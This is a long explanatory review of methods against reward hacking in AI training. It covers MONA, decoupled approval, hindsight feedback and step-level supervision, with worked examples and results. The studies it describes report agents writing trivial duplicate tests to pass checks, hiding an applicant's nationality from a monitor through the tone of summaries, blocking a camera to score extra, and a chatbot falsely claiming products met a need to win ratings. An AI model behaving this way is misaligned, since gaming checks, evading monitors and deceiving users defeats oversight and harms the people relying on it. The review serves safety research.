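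The closest test with language models separates a model's grades for its own work from its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks. When the models' grades for their own answers determined their reward, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy, especially in summarization. Grade inflation fell when the grades no longer affected reward, but the models could still be significantly overconfident. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether its developer releases it. Their method doesn't sample a separate query action, so it doesn't show how DA-PG would perform on a language model.

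## Judging actions without seeing their results

Decoupled approval changes which action the overseer rates. In MONA, the overseer still rates the action the system took, but the method changes how much later events count towards that action's score.

### The two objectives

Suppose an agent is in situation s at step i. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j) over all later steps j

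Here r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. MONA looks for the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's foresight approval.

Under MONA, each reward still trains the action that directly earned it, but no longer trains earlier actions. This requires only a small change to an ordinary training program. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent finish an episode, split the record into single steps, added the approval to each step's reward, and trained on each step as if it were a complete episode.

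In the MONA paper's programming task, the agent first writes tests, which earn up to 0.1 for being valid and correct, and then writes code, which earns up to 1 for the share of those tests it passes. Suppose the agent could write ten varied tests or ten copies of one trivial test, and either set would earn the full 0.1. Its code would pass 60% of the varied tests and all the trivial ones. Ignoring some penalties for length and formatting, ordinary training would credit the varied tests with 0.7 and the trivial ones with 1.1. MONA would credit both sets with 0.1 because it leaves out the later reward for the code.

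MONA therefore removes the agent's reason to write trivial tests without giving it a reason to write thorough ones. If thorough tests would have helped the agent write better code, it cannot learn that from the code's results, so the overseer has to know that thorough tests help and reward the agent for writing them.

Farquhar and colleagues also formalize the change with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that training credits to that action. Ordinary training puts every later situation and reward on such a path, while MONA keeps only those of the current step. The approval is still on the path, so the agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is.

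### What ideal and expert approval can achieve

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well a MONA agent can do. Both use a policy's value in a situation, which is the total future reward expected from following the policy from that point on.

In the first result, the approval for an action is the value of the situation it leads to, assuming an optimal policy from then on. An agent that maximizes immediate reward plus this value satisfies the Bellman equation, the standard condition for an optimal policy. With this ideal approval, MONA finds an optimal policy even though training optimizes only one step ahead.

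But an overseer who can give ideal approval already knows how well the best policy would do from every situation, so there is little left to discover. The resulting policy is also optimal only for the reward used to calculate approval. If that is the observed reward and it has a flaw, the overseer will approve of exploiting the flaw. In the programming task, an overseer who perfectly forecast the observed reward would approve of trivial tests. A developer who wants to prevent this needs an overseer who forecasts how well actions achieve what the designers intended, but then the theorem no longer guarantees the highest observed reward.

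The second result replaces the best possible policy with the policy of an expert who may make mistakes. MONA then does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because the agent can always take the expert's action and departs from it only when another action, followed by the expert's usual play, would earn more. Perfect imitation would only match the expert. Both results assume accurate values and perfect optimization.

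An agent guided by expert approval can still miss a good plan. Suppose a familiar opening earns an expert 5 points. An unfamiliar opening, X, earns 10 if the player follows it with Y, but the expert would never think of Y and would earn only 3 after X. The expert therefore values X at 3, and the agent plays the familiar opening. The agent matches the expert's score, as the theorem guarantees, but earns half of what it would have earned by playing X and then Y.

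A developer could recover the missing plan by measuring how well the improved agent does from each situation and using those values as the next round's approval. In a small problem, the agent would learn to play Y after X, the value of X would rise to 10, and the agent would choose X in the next round. This is policy iteration, a standard method that ends with an optimal policy. The agent would also learn any reward hack of the same form, because the approval would come from what its later behaviour earned.

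AlphaGo's Move 37 has the same structure as opening X. Suppose a professional gives an ordinary move a 50% chance of winning and Move 37 a 45% chance. An agent trained with MONA on those judgements plays the ordinary move. Even if the agent won 90% of games after playing Move 37, the reward for winning would arrive many moves later and train only the final move. An overseer who raised their estimate because of those wins would be using outcomes as feedback, which MONA rules out.

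An agent trained on the professional's judgement could still beat the professional, because it would play the move the professional rated highest in every position, including moves the professional would have overlooked at the board.

In Go, missing a move like Move 37 only weakens play. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands might be a discovery, or it might have led to a situation where the score is no longer accurate. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot always tell which, and MONA gives up both kinds of strategy.

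### Test-driven programming

In the programming task, agents trained with MONA wrote better code than agents trained the ordinary way, despite earning less observed reward. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, ten times with each method. After about 500 training steps, they asked the ordinary agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, so its program passed every test by returning the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function.

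The size of MONA's improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers lowered the model's starting ability with a prompt saying it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without the prompt, the model already solved such problems so well that training could not have improved its code. Ordinary training still led to reward hacking in that case, and the MONA agent learned nothing new. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can ruin performance where MONA preserves or restores it, but it provides little evidence about how well MONA teaches a model new abilities.

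The variety of the MONA agent's tests probably also came mostly from the model's earlier training. The reward for writing tests did not depend on how much of the problem they covered, so MONA had no direct way to improve coverage.

### Loan review

The second task tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. The agent reads a made-up loan application, writes a summary, and then uses only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor lowers the reward if the summary refers to the applicant's nationality. A decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

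Farquhar and colleagues biased the labels on purpose. The applicant's cash flow, meaning whether income exceeds expenses, predicts the label 70% of the time. Nationality predicts it every time, since all Welsh applicants have the label "accept" and all English ones "reject". An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

on average, while an agent that uses it can earn 1.

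The MONA agent reached roughly 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. Both avoided almost all the monitor's penalties. The ordinary agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh and an English applicant had the same finances, it described the Welsh applicant's prospects favourably and the English applicant's doubtfully. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same. Each method had five training runs.

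MONA's maximum observed reward is 0.6 points lower, which corresponds to 70% of decisions matching the labels instead of 100%. The designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and MONA loses nothing by that standard.

MONA would lose just as much performance if the hidden information were legitimate. Suppose the labels depended on the applicant's repayment record, and neither the instructions nor the reward criteria for the summary mentioned it. Ordinary training would teach the agent to include the record, because its decisions would then earn more reward. MONA doesn't use the decision's reward to train the summary, so the agent would include the record only if it already tended to or if the overseer recognized its importance.

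The monitor contributed little to the results. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The task therefore mainly tests the short horizon and reveals little about how much good approval can add.

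### The optimization horizon as a dial

Camera Dropbox, the third task, lets researchers vary the optimization horizon. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

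The approval in this task is the value of each situation under a policy that behaves as intended, sometimes with random errors added. The agent optimizes reward over a horizon of M steps, and the approval accounts for consequences beyond that. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. Noisier approval made the one-step agent fail more often, so the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the approval had large errors, Farquhar and colleagues could find a horizon that gave strong performance without reward hacking.

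Small errors matter because neighbouring situations have similar approval. If the intended policy needs d more steps, its value is about 1 − 0.01d. A step towards the goal therefore scores only about 0.02 higher than a step away from it, and an error of 0.1 easily reverses the order. The errors are part of the approval function itself, so an error in a given situation is a bias that persists throughout training. A longer horizon can help because it includes the actual reward of 1 for moving a box into the hole, which is large enough to outweigh many of the errors.

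With no approval, the agent avoided reward hacking better than it did with very noisy approval, but it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

The safe range of horizons also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version of the task where blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could use a longer horizon without learning to hack. Developers usually don't know how many steps an undiscovered hack requires, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing a conservative horizon.

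They also trained neural networks on Camera Dropbox. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reported the final rates from their published data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These results used exact approval. In Heath's own short pilot runs, which used approval learned from examples, the agent mostly failed at the task.

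In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this habit in about as many training steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so its success did not depend on keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

MONA lost almost nothing in intended performance here, but it had the most favourable kind of approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. A developer with such a policy would not need to train another, except to study the method.

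### Why the dial is uneven

Lengthening the horizon usually raises observed reward, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with three steps in which the agent's only real choice is the first one. A one-step agent takes the upper path and earns 91 in total. A two-step agent takes the lower path and earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce this result:

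| Horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent does well because the path with the better first reward happens to have the better third reward too. Only an agent that uses the full horizon is guaranteed to get the best total.

For the same reason, a short horizon does not rule out long reward hacks. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step earns a high immediate reward, and then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, since long hacks that produce convincing results are hard to find by accident.

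A horizon longer than one step also doesn't completely exclude later rewards. With a two-step horizon, the training signal for the first action depends partly on the reward the second action earns. But training has shaped the second action to earn reward at the third step, so the third reward still affects the first action indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than ordinary training, although they say its effects are hard to predict.

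### From prediction to full replay

Foresight approval can be based on prediction alone, on actual outcomes, or on something in between. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, which the table lists roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | What the agent can learn | How reward hacking can return |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps in plans the overseer could carry out | A single action can mislead the overseer |
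| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Steps whose merit the overseer can see | A single action can mislead the overseer |
| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | Steps that these stronger predictors understand | They may foresee a high score without reporting that a hack causes it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | Steps that turn out to help the overseer, even for unforeseen reasons | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
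| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Whatever works in the simulator | The AI can use any hack that the simulator reproduces |
| The AI finishes the task in reality and training uses the final reward | Whatever ordinary training can teach | The AI can use any hack available to ordinary training |

The experiments with language models mainly used the second construction, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right one. It is less restrictive than the first because the overseer only has to judge the plan, not produce it. In the earlier example, an expert who would not think of Y values opening X at 3 under the first construction, but might rate it higher under the second if they expect the agent to find a good continuation.

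A professional who knew that AlphaGo was the stronger player might approve of Move 37 for that reason alone. That extra trust is risky because an overseer who routinely gave a stronger system the benefit of the doubt would also approve of odd steps that set up a reward hack.

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that depends on outcomes in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen language model, which does not change during training. The frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. This setup is conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the agent being trained did not make the scored decision.

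The exploit returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. As before, switching the applicants' nationalities changed the decisions. Nationality had no such effect when approval came from a language model that only rated the summary.

Freezing the decision-maker prevents the agent from developing a private code with its future self, but the agent can still influence a reader whose reactions stay the same. A further test of the ordinary agent distinguished between these two effects. Early in training, a frozen model could use the agent's summaries almost as well as the agent could, so the hack must have worked on other readers too. Later, the agent earned much more from its own summaries than the frozen model did, which suggests it had learned to read signals the frozen model missed.

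When the final score is accurate, replaying outcomes provides useful information about actions the overseer misjudged. The loan labels were deliberately unfair, so the experiment could not show this benefit. Farquhar and colleagues left it to future work to measure the trade-off between safety and creativity along the spectrum in a realistic setting.

### When a short horizon speeds learning

A short horizon can also make learning faster. In the simplest form of ordinary training, the credit for an action includes random variation from every later step. If each of 50 steps adds variation with a standard deviation of 1, the total reward has a variance of 50, compared with 1 for a single step. If foresight approval reflects the same difference between two actions with only one step's noise, the developer needs about a fiftieth as many samples to detect it. Baselines and learned value estimates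 reduce this advantage, and noisy approval reduces it further.

Short horizons can help even when the reward is perfectly accurate. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that estimate from data how the world responds to actions. They proved that a longer horizon increases the number of policies that could turn out to be best. With 10 situations and 2 actions, this number grows from 1 when only the immediate reward counts to at least 256 at a sufficiently long horizon. With little data, a planner that chooses among many policies may pick one that looks good only because of errors in its estimates. A shorter horizon limits this overfitting by leaving fewer policies to choose from.

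Their result can be written in terms of the planning horizon H, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If no single reward exceeds 1, then with high probability

loss ≤ (H_true − H) + 2H² × √(L/(2n))

H_true is the horizon the developer will use to judge the policy, n is the number of observations of each action in each situation, and L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second is the loss from errors in the estimates. If L stays fixed, the bound is lowest when H is proportional to √n, so four times as much data doubles the best H.

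The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon in practice. But Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 randomly generated problems with a true horizon of about 100 steps, where the best planning horizon could be shorter than the true one and tended to grow with the amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) reports that the best horizon also grows when the learner has better prior knowledge of how the world works.

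Current systems show a similar effect. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that learns to simulate its surroundings and plans inside the simulation, replanning from a real observation at every step. On four control tasks, the system performed best when it planned between 6 and 14 steps ahead. When it planned 20 steps ahead, its performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with its normal six steps, because errors in the simulation compound. Planning also took more than three times as long.

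More data reduces overfitting, so a developer worried only about overfitting should gradually lengthen the horizon as data accumulate. But a developer who uses MONA to protect against reward hacking has to keep the horizon short, because more data does not correct a flawed reward and gives the agent more chances to find the flaw.

The same difference separates MONA from a method with almost the same formula. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with a heuristic h, a guess at the value of each situation, and change the reward and discount factor to

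new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ) × γ × E[h(next situation)]

new discount factor = λ × γ

When λ is 1, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. When λ is 0, training uses only the immediate reward and the guess about the future. If the guess comes from an overseer's foresight, the objective is in effect MONA's.

Cheng and colleagues show that an inaccurate guess can still be useful. In their example, an agent in a row of ten cells has to pass through a cell with a small penalty to reach the better end. With λ at 0.5, they tried two heuristics, the value of moving at random and the value of a short-sighted policy that took a small nearby reward. Moving at random earned less from the starting cell than the short-sighted policy did, but its values rose and fell in the same pattern as the true ones. The agent learned the best policy when it used the random-movement values, but not when it used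 the short-sighted policy's values. Likewise, a MONA overseer needs to rank the available actions correctly more than it needs to predict their exact rewards.

Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so a poor guess has less and less effect. Their method sped up several algorithms on simulated robots and computer games. A MONA developer who raised λ in the same way would gradually restore the incentive for long reward hacks. MONA can therefore learn faster at first, but the overseer's errors will keep affecting training unless the overseer improves.

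A short horizon also doesn't reduce performance when ordinary training fails to find a better long-term plan. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win cheaply. Agents given ordinary training sometimes tried this kind of cooperation but then settled into the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA. The researchers attributed this to their training set-up and treated the result as inconclusive.

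### Evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents now often work over many turns, each made up of an action, such as a web search or a command, and the response to it. No study appears to have compared one-turn and full horizons by training the same agent on a long, realistic task with the same foresight approval in both cases. Related experiments from 2026 show what such a comparison would have to measure.

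*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studied agents that use tools and receive a score only when a program checks the final state of a database or file system. In 98% of runs, measured progress changed at only one turn, when the agent wrote its results. With a one-turn horizon, this score alone would leave all the earlier turns untrained, so their training signal would have to come entirely from approval. The paper also found that spreading the final score evenly over all turns worked better than concentrating it on selected turns, even when those turns were chosen by measured progress. It did not test an overseer's foresight, which could be informative at turns where measured progress is zero.

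When an agent makes several useful searches and then a mistake, training on the final result penalizes the searches along with the mistake. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead scored each turn separately by estimating how much it contributed. Agents trained this way on long search tasks improved earlier and levelled off sooner. MONA would also avoid penalizing the useful searches, since a later mistake cannot lower an earlier action's score.

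These findings suggest that the quality of turn-by-turn feedback matters a great deal. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from two tasks. In FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle, the exact value of every move can be calculated, and training with those values made the agent more reliable, especially when it had few turns. On a tool-use test, where exact values can't be calculated, methods with more detailed feedback did about as well as training on the final result.

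The main comparison was between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after ordinary multi-turn training. A FrozenLake puzzle counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. With all 70 turns available, training raised the share of solved puzzles from 61.6% to 72.4%. With a quarter of the turns available, training lowered it slightly, from 30.3% to 28.7%.

The training improved the model's actions right after an error, but not in general. When the trained and original models faced the same situations, the trained one chose the better action in 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of those in a programming task. Immediately after a planted error, these figures were 65.7% and 67.3%. The trained model also solved 51.3% of the FrozenLake puzzles that contained a planted error, compared with 38.6% for the original.

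Much of what this agent gained from multi-turn training was therefore the ability to recover from mistakes. A MONA overseer could reward good recoveries too, because they would judge each action in the situation the agent had reached. But they would have to recognize a good recovery without seeing whether it worked. Zhu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, not with a model trained one turn at a time, so their results don't show how much of this ability an agent would lose if it were trained with a short optimization horizon. The number of turns an agent may take is also separate from how many later rewards are used to train each action.

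Outcome checks and judgements may work best together. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how researchers assign credit in language-model training, describes a framework that uses each type of feedback where it is most reliable. The framework did significantly better than either automatic checks or a language model's judgements alone. MONA can combine the two to some extent, since an automatic check may still score the action that directly produces the result, but it cannot use that check to correct a poor judgement of an earlier action.

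## The cost and quality of the overseer's judgement

Because MONA never uses results to correct a poor judgement, the overseer has to know in advance which actions will turn out well. Under decoupled approval, the overseer also has to judge actions that the system may never perform.

Uesato and colleagues only require the overseer to rate the better of two actions higher, not to make exact forecasts. But their theory also assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough for the highest-rated action to be the best one in the long run. Ratings can be roughly right and still not meet this assumption.

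### How a small error reverses a ranking

Suppose an assistant can book a trip right away or first ask the traveller about dates. MONA scores each action as its immediate reward plus the overseer's prediction of its later value.

| Action | Immediate reward | True later value | True total | Predicted later value | Score in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Ask first | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

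Asking first is better by 1 point, but the overseer underestimates its later value by 1.5, so training favours booking at once. If the overseer instead underestimated both later values by 3, booking would score 4 and asking 5, and training would still favour asking. Asking ranks higher as long as the overseer's underestimate of it exceeds the underestimate of booking by less than 1 point.

More ratings would average out random errors, but if the overseer makes the same error every time, further training only makes the assistant more likely to book immediately.

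Small losses can add up over a long task. If each of the overseer's predictions is within e of the true value under the best policy, the agent can lose up to 2e at each step, because the overseer may underrate the best action by e and overrate a worse one by e. With e at 0.1 and 50 steps, the worst case is a loss of 10 points. The usual loss is much smaller, because the worst case requires the errors to favour a worse action at every step.

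### Rating for the learner's present skill

As in the REALab tasks, an action's value also depends on how well the agent will carry on from it. Consider an assistant that can correct a large spreadsheet by hand, which is worth 6 points, or write a script to do it. A working script is worth 10 and a faulty one costs 5. If the assistant's scripts work with probability p, writing one is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

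A perfect assistant should write the script, but one whose scripts work 40% of the time can expect only 1 point from writing one. It should work by hand until its scripts work about 73% of the time.

An overseer who rates actions as if the assistant were perfect will steer it towards writing scripts too early. This loses an average of 5 points each time, though the assistant gets practice at writing scripts. Rating actions for the assistant's present skill avoids the loss, but it gives the assistant less practice and the overseer has to keep revising the ratings. A rating given when p was 40% is wrong once p passes 73%, so the developer has to pay for a new one.

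The overseer also needs to know p. The easiest way to learn it is to watch how the assistant's scripts turn out, but approval would then depend on outcomes. If the scripts only appeared to work, the overseer would approve of more of them. A developer could instead test script-writing separately on spreadsheets with known answers. This still uses outcomes, but in tests where a script that only appears to work is easier to spot.

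Looking ahead seems to come naturally to people. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that human feedback often contains foresight.

### How many actions to judge, and how large

Uesato and colleagues explain decoupled approval by comparing it with an impractical scheme called human-in-the-loop approval. Before each action, the agent sends a person a description of what it proposes to do, and it acts only after the person has scored the proposal. The action therefore cannot corrupt its own score. At 10,000 actions a day and 30 seconds per score, this would take 83 hours of judgement a day, and the agent would spend all that time waiting.

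Decoupled approval removes the wait. The overseer could also judge a random 1% of the queries, which would take 50 minutes a day, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

Uesato and colleagues contrast their method, which asks for feedback on the agent's current situation, with an earlier design that asks about a situation chosen at random. Their method probably makes better use of the overseer's time. If an agent meets only 1,000 of a million possible situations, an overseer who rates situations at random would give 99.9% of the ratings to situations the agent never meets.

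The amount of labour MONA requires from the overseer depends on what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend shrinking the step to the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a programming agent's whole day of work is one step, the overseer makes only one judgement, but the agent can complete a reward hack within that step. Reward hacking is possible even when the step is writing a single program. In their programming task, the agent could write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the listed answers without solving the problem.

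If the day is divided into a hundred steps, the overseer has to make a hundred judgements. Each step is easier to inspect for tricks, but its value is harder to judge because it is further from a finished product, so more of the training signal has to come from the overseer's predictions.

The agent could save the overseer time by explaining why an action is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Training would reward convincing explanations along with good actions.

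### Learning approval from examples

Another way to save labour is to train a model that predicts approval and use it in place of the overseer. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox, the grid task in which an agent can block a camera and then push in two boxes instead of one. Two simple classifiers took the time, situation and action as inputs. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, and the other the probability of a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with estimates of 60% and 10% would receive an approval of 0.5.

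In the best of these runs, the agent behaved as intended in 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. Heath observed no reward hacking in either.

Much of this gap may come from undertraining. The agents with exact approval had trained for about a million steps, or 20,000 full-length episodes of 50 steps. Heath trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, and the best run used 1,536, or about 31 full-length episodes. The agent's average return was −0.363. With a penalty of 0.01 points per step, an agent that wandered for all 50 steps without pushing in a box would score −0.5, so this agent had hardly begun to learn the task.

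A run with exact approval and the same 1,536 steps would help separate the two causes. Heath's software includes that option, but the paper reports no such run. If exact approval also produced about 12% intended behaviour, using learned approval would have made almost no difference to performance at that stage of training. If it produced 60%, most of the shorter run's shortfall would be due to the quality of the learned approval.

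Chance may also have played a large part. The best run was not the one trained longest, and it used 512 examples for its classifiers, while some other runs used 2,048. Heath ran most settings only once, and the best of many single runs is likely to overstate what its settings usually achieve.

The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails to push in one box 88% of the time will seldom manage to block the camera and push in two. Heath makes the same point and adds that longer training might lead to either competence or hacking.

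The method also needs labelled examples of hacks to train the second classifier. A program can label those in a grid world. But MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent hacks nobody knows how to recognize, and a developer worried about those would have no examples of them.

### Feedback after the outcome

An overseer who sees what happened no longer has to predict it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that seeing the outcome can also make feedback harder to manipulate. When users rate a chatbot right after talking to it, their ratings reflect what they believe will happen, and the chatbot has just influenced that belief. It can therefore earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic.

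In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a separate model simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing that result. The developer can leave the conversation out of the simulator's input, so that the chatbot's claims cannot affect the simulated result of a given decision. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

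The main experiment was about shopping. The chatbot knew the features of three products, such as the resolution of a television, and the user had to ask about them. The researchers measured how well the user did as follows:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that didn't meet the user's requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A user who paid $1,250 when a suitable product cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

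A language model with 70 billion parameters played the user, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was better. Training for each task used 10,000 of these comparisons.

A chatbot with 7 billion parameters trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' average score was −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight, on feedback given after the outcomes were simulated, its rating was 0.41 and the users' score was 0.18. The users' score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of a much larger one. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. The one trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

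Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 8 billion parameters on 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. Those who had bought something could then return it, and a return counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
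| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Users' score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. But these participants tested only the finished chatbots, because the language model had supplied all the training feedback.

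The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 44% accuracy. After training on the shopping task alone, accuracy was 43% with immediate feedback and 50% with hindsight feedback.

In other tasks, the simulation may have to cover a long period. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for a judgement based on N steps of outcomes. If rewards lie within a range of 1 and the discount factor is γ, the estimated difference in value between two policies is off by at most

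γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation of a purchase can stop once the user learns whether the television is suitable, but career advice might need a simulation of several years. The bound assumes the simulated steps are accurate, and accuracy is harder to maintain over longer periods.

### The disagreement over hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues use hindsight against sycophancy, a single-step reward hack, and that outcome-based feedback can bring back multi-step hacks. They cite the loan experiment in which approval came from a frozen model's decisions and the agent learned to signal nationality through tone. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it safer to keep foresight approval and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking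 the system's work.

The two results are compatible because the outcomes in the experiments differed in quality. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the product met the user's requirement. Hindsight helped there because this outcome was very close to what the designers cared about and a better measure than the user's first impression. In the loan task, hindsight did harm because the labels were deliberately unfair, so feedback based on them rewarded unfair decisions.

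Neither experiment addresses the problem studied in the other. The shopping chatbots had little opportunity to set up a later reward hack, because each conversation led to a single decision and the user's requirement stayed fixed. An assistant that advised someone for months might persuade them to want less, and its recommendations would then look good in hindsight. The loan experiment didn't test whether an overseer without access to outcomes would believe a chatbot's false claims.

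The shopping experiment also doesn't show that outcomes were necessary. Each television's resolution was in the chatbot's product data before the conversation began, so an overseer who could read that data could have given the false 8K claim a low rating without waiting for a purchase. MONA allows this because it excludes the consequences of an action, not facts that existed beforehand. Giving the product data to an evaluator who rated immediately would show how much of the improvement depended on seeing outcomes.

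For other questions, such as whether a treatment will work for a particular patient, no document contains the answer until the outcome is known.

### Learning from 15 minutes of feedback

Approval takes labour, but it can greatly reduce the experience a system needs. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling from images of the screen. After 10 minutes of practice, each person watched an agent play for 15 minutes and scored its behaviour. The agent learned to predict these scores and always chose the action with the highest predicted score, so it optimized approval myopically.

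A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 scores. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Two standard reinforcement learning methods failed to learn the game in the same 15 minutes, and such methods had still not learned to play it well after 50 to 100 million steps. That is at least 2,700 times as much experience as a session provides, since 15 minutes at about 20 steps a second is about 18,000 steps.

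The trainers already understood bowling, while the standard methods had to learn it. They could also rate a throw within seconds, whereas the game gave points only occasionally. Warnell and colleagues also gave the network a head start by first training part of it on unrated images of the game.

This experiment provides only limited support for foresight approval, because the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell. The scores usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, so part of the approval was based on hindsight. When the researchers assumed a shorter delay between an action and its score, the agents did worse.

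Under MONA, a developer could treat a whole bowling throw as one step and use the number of fallen pins as its immediate reward. But if each movement before the throw were a separate step, the score for that movement could not depend on how many pins fell. Waiting for the result would also not help an overseer if the task took months to produce one.

Approval saves the most labour on tasks like bowling, where an ordinary person can tell good actions from bad ones almost at once. An expert may need an hour to review a step in a legal argument or a large program, so a thousand such judgements would take about six months of full-time work.

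### Marking each step or only the answer

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares the two kinds of labels on arithmetic word problems. It measures final-answer error, which is how often a solution ends in the wrong answer, and trace error, which covers mistakes in the reasoning. It concludes that outcome labels reduce final-answer error efficiently, but that reducing trace error takes feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. Outcome labels are therefore a good choice when someone can check the answer quickly and, unlike in teaching, the answer is all that matters.

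If each step of a 10-step solution has an independent 95% chance of being correct, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong, about 60% of solutions will be right. The other 40% have an average of 1.25 wrong steps each, but an outcome label lowers the score of all 10, so nearly nine in ten of the penalized steps are correct. A learner given many such labels will eventually find which steps tend to cause errors. Step labels identify the wrong steps directly, but a person who spends 30 seconds on each step needs 83 hours to mark 1,000 solutions. A computer can compare 1,000 final answers with an answer key in almost no time.

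The advantage of outcome labels depends on having an answer key. There is no answer key for planning somebody's week, and an overseer may take as long to judge an assistant's finished plan as to judge its parts.

Step labels alone don't prevent multi-step reward hacking. In the MONA experiments with language models, the agents trained the ordinary way received the same step-by-step feedback as the MONA agents and still learned to hack. Farquhar and colleagues point out that combining step-by-step feedback with ordinary optimization encourages a process that both looks good and earns a high final reward. A developer who wants MONA's protection has to pay for the labels and also train each step without the later rewards.

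### Using AI models as judges

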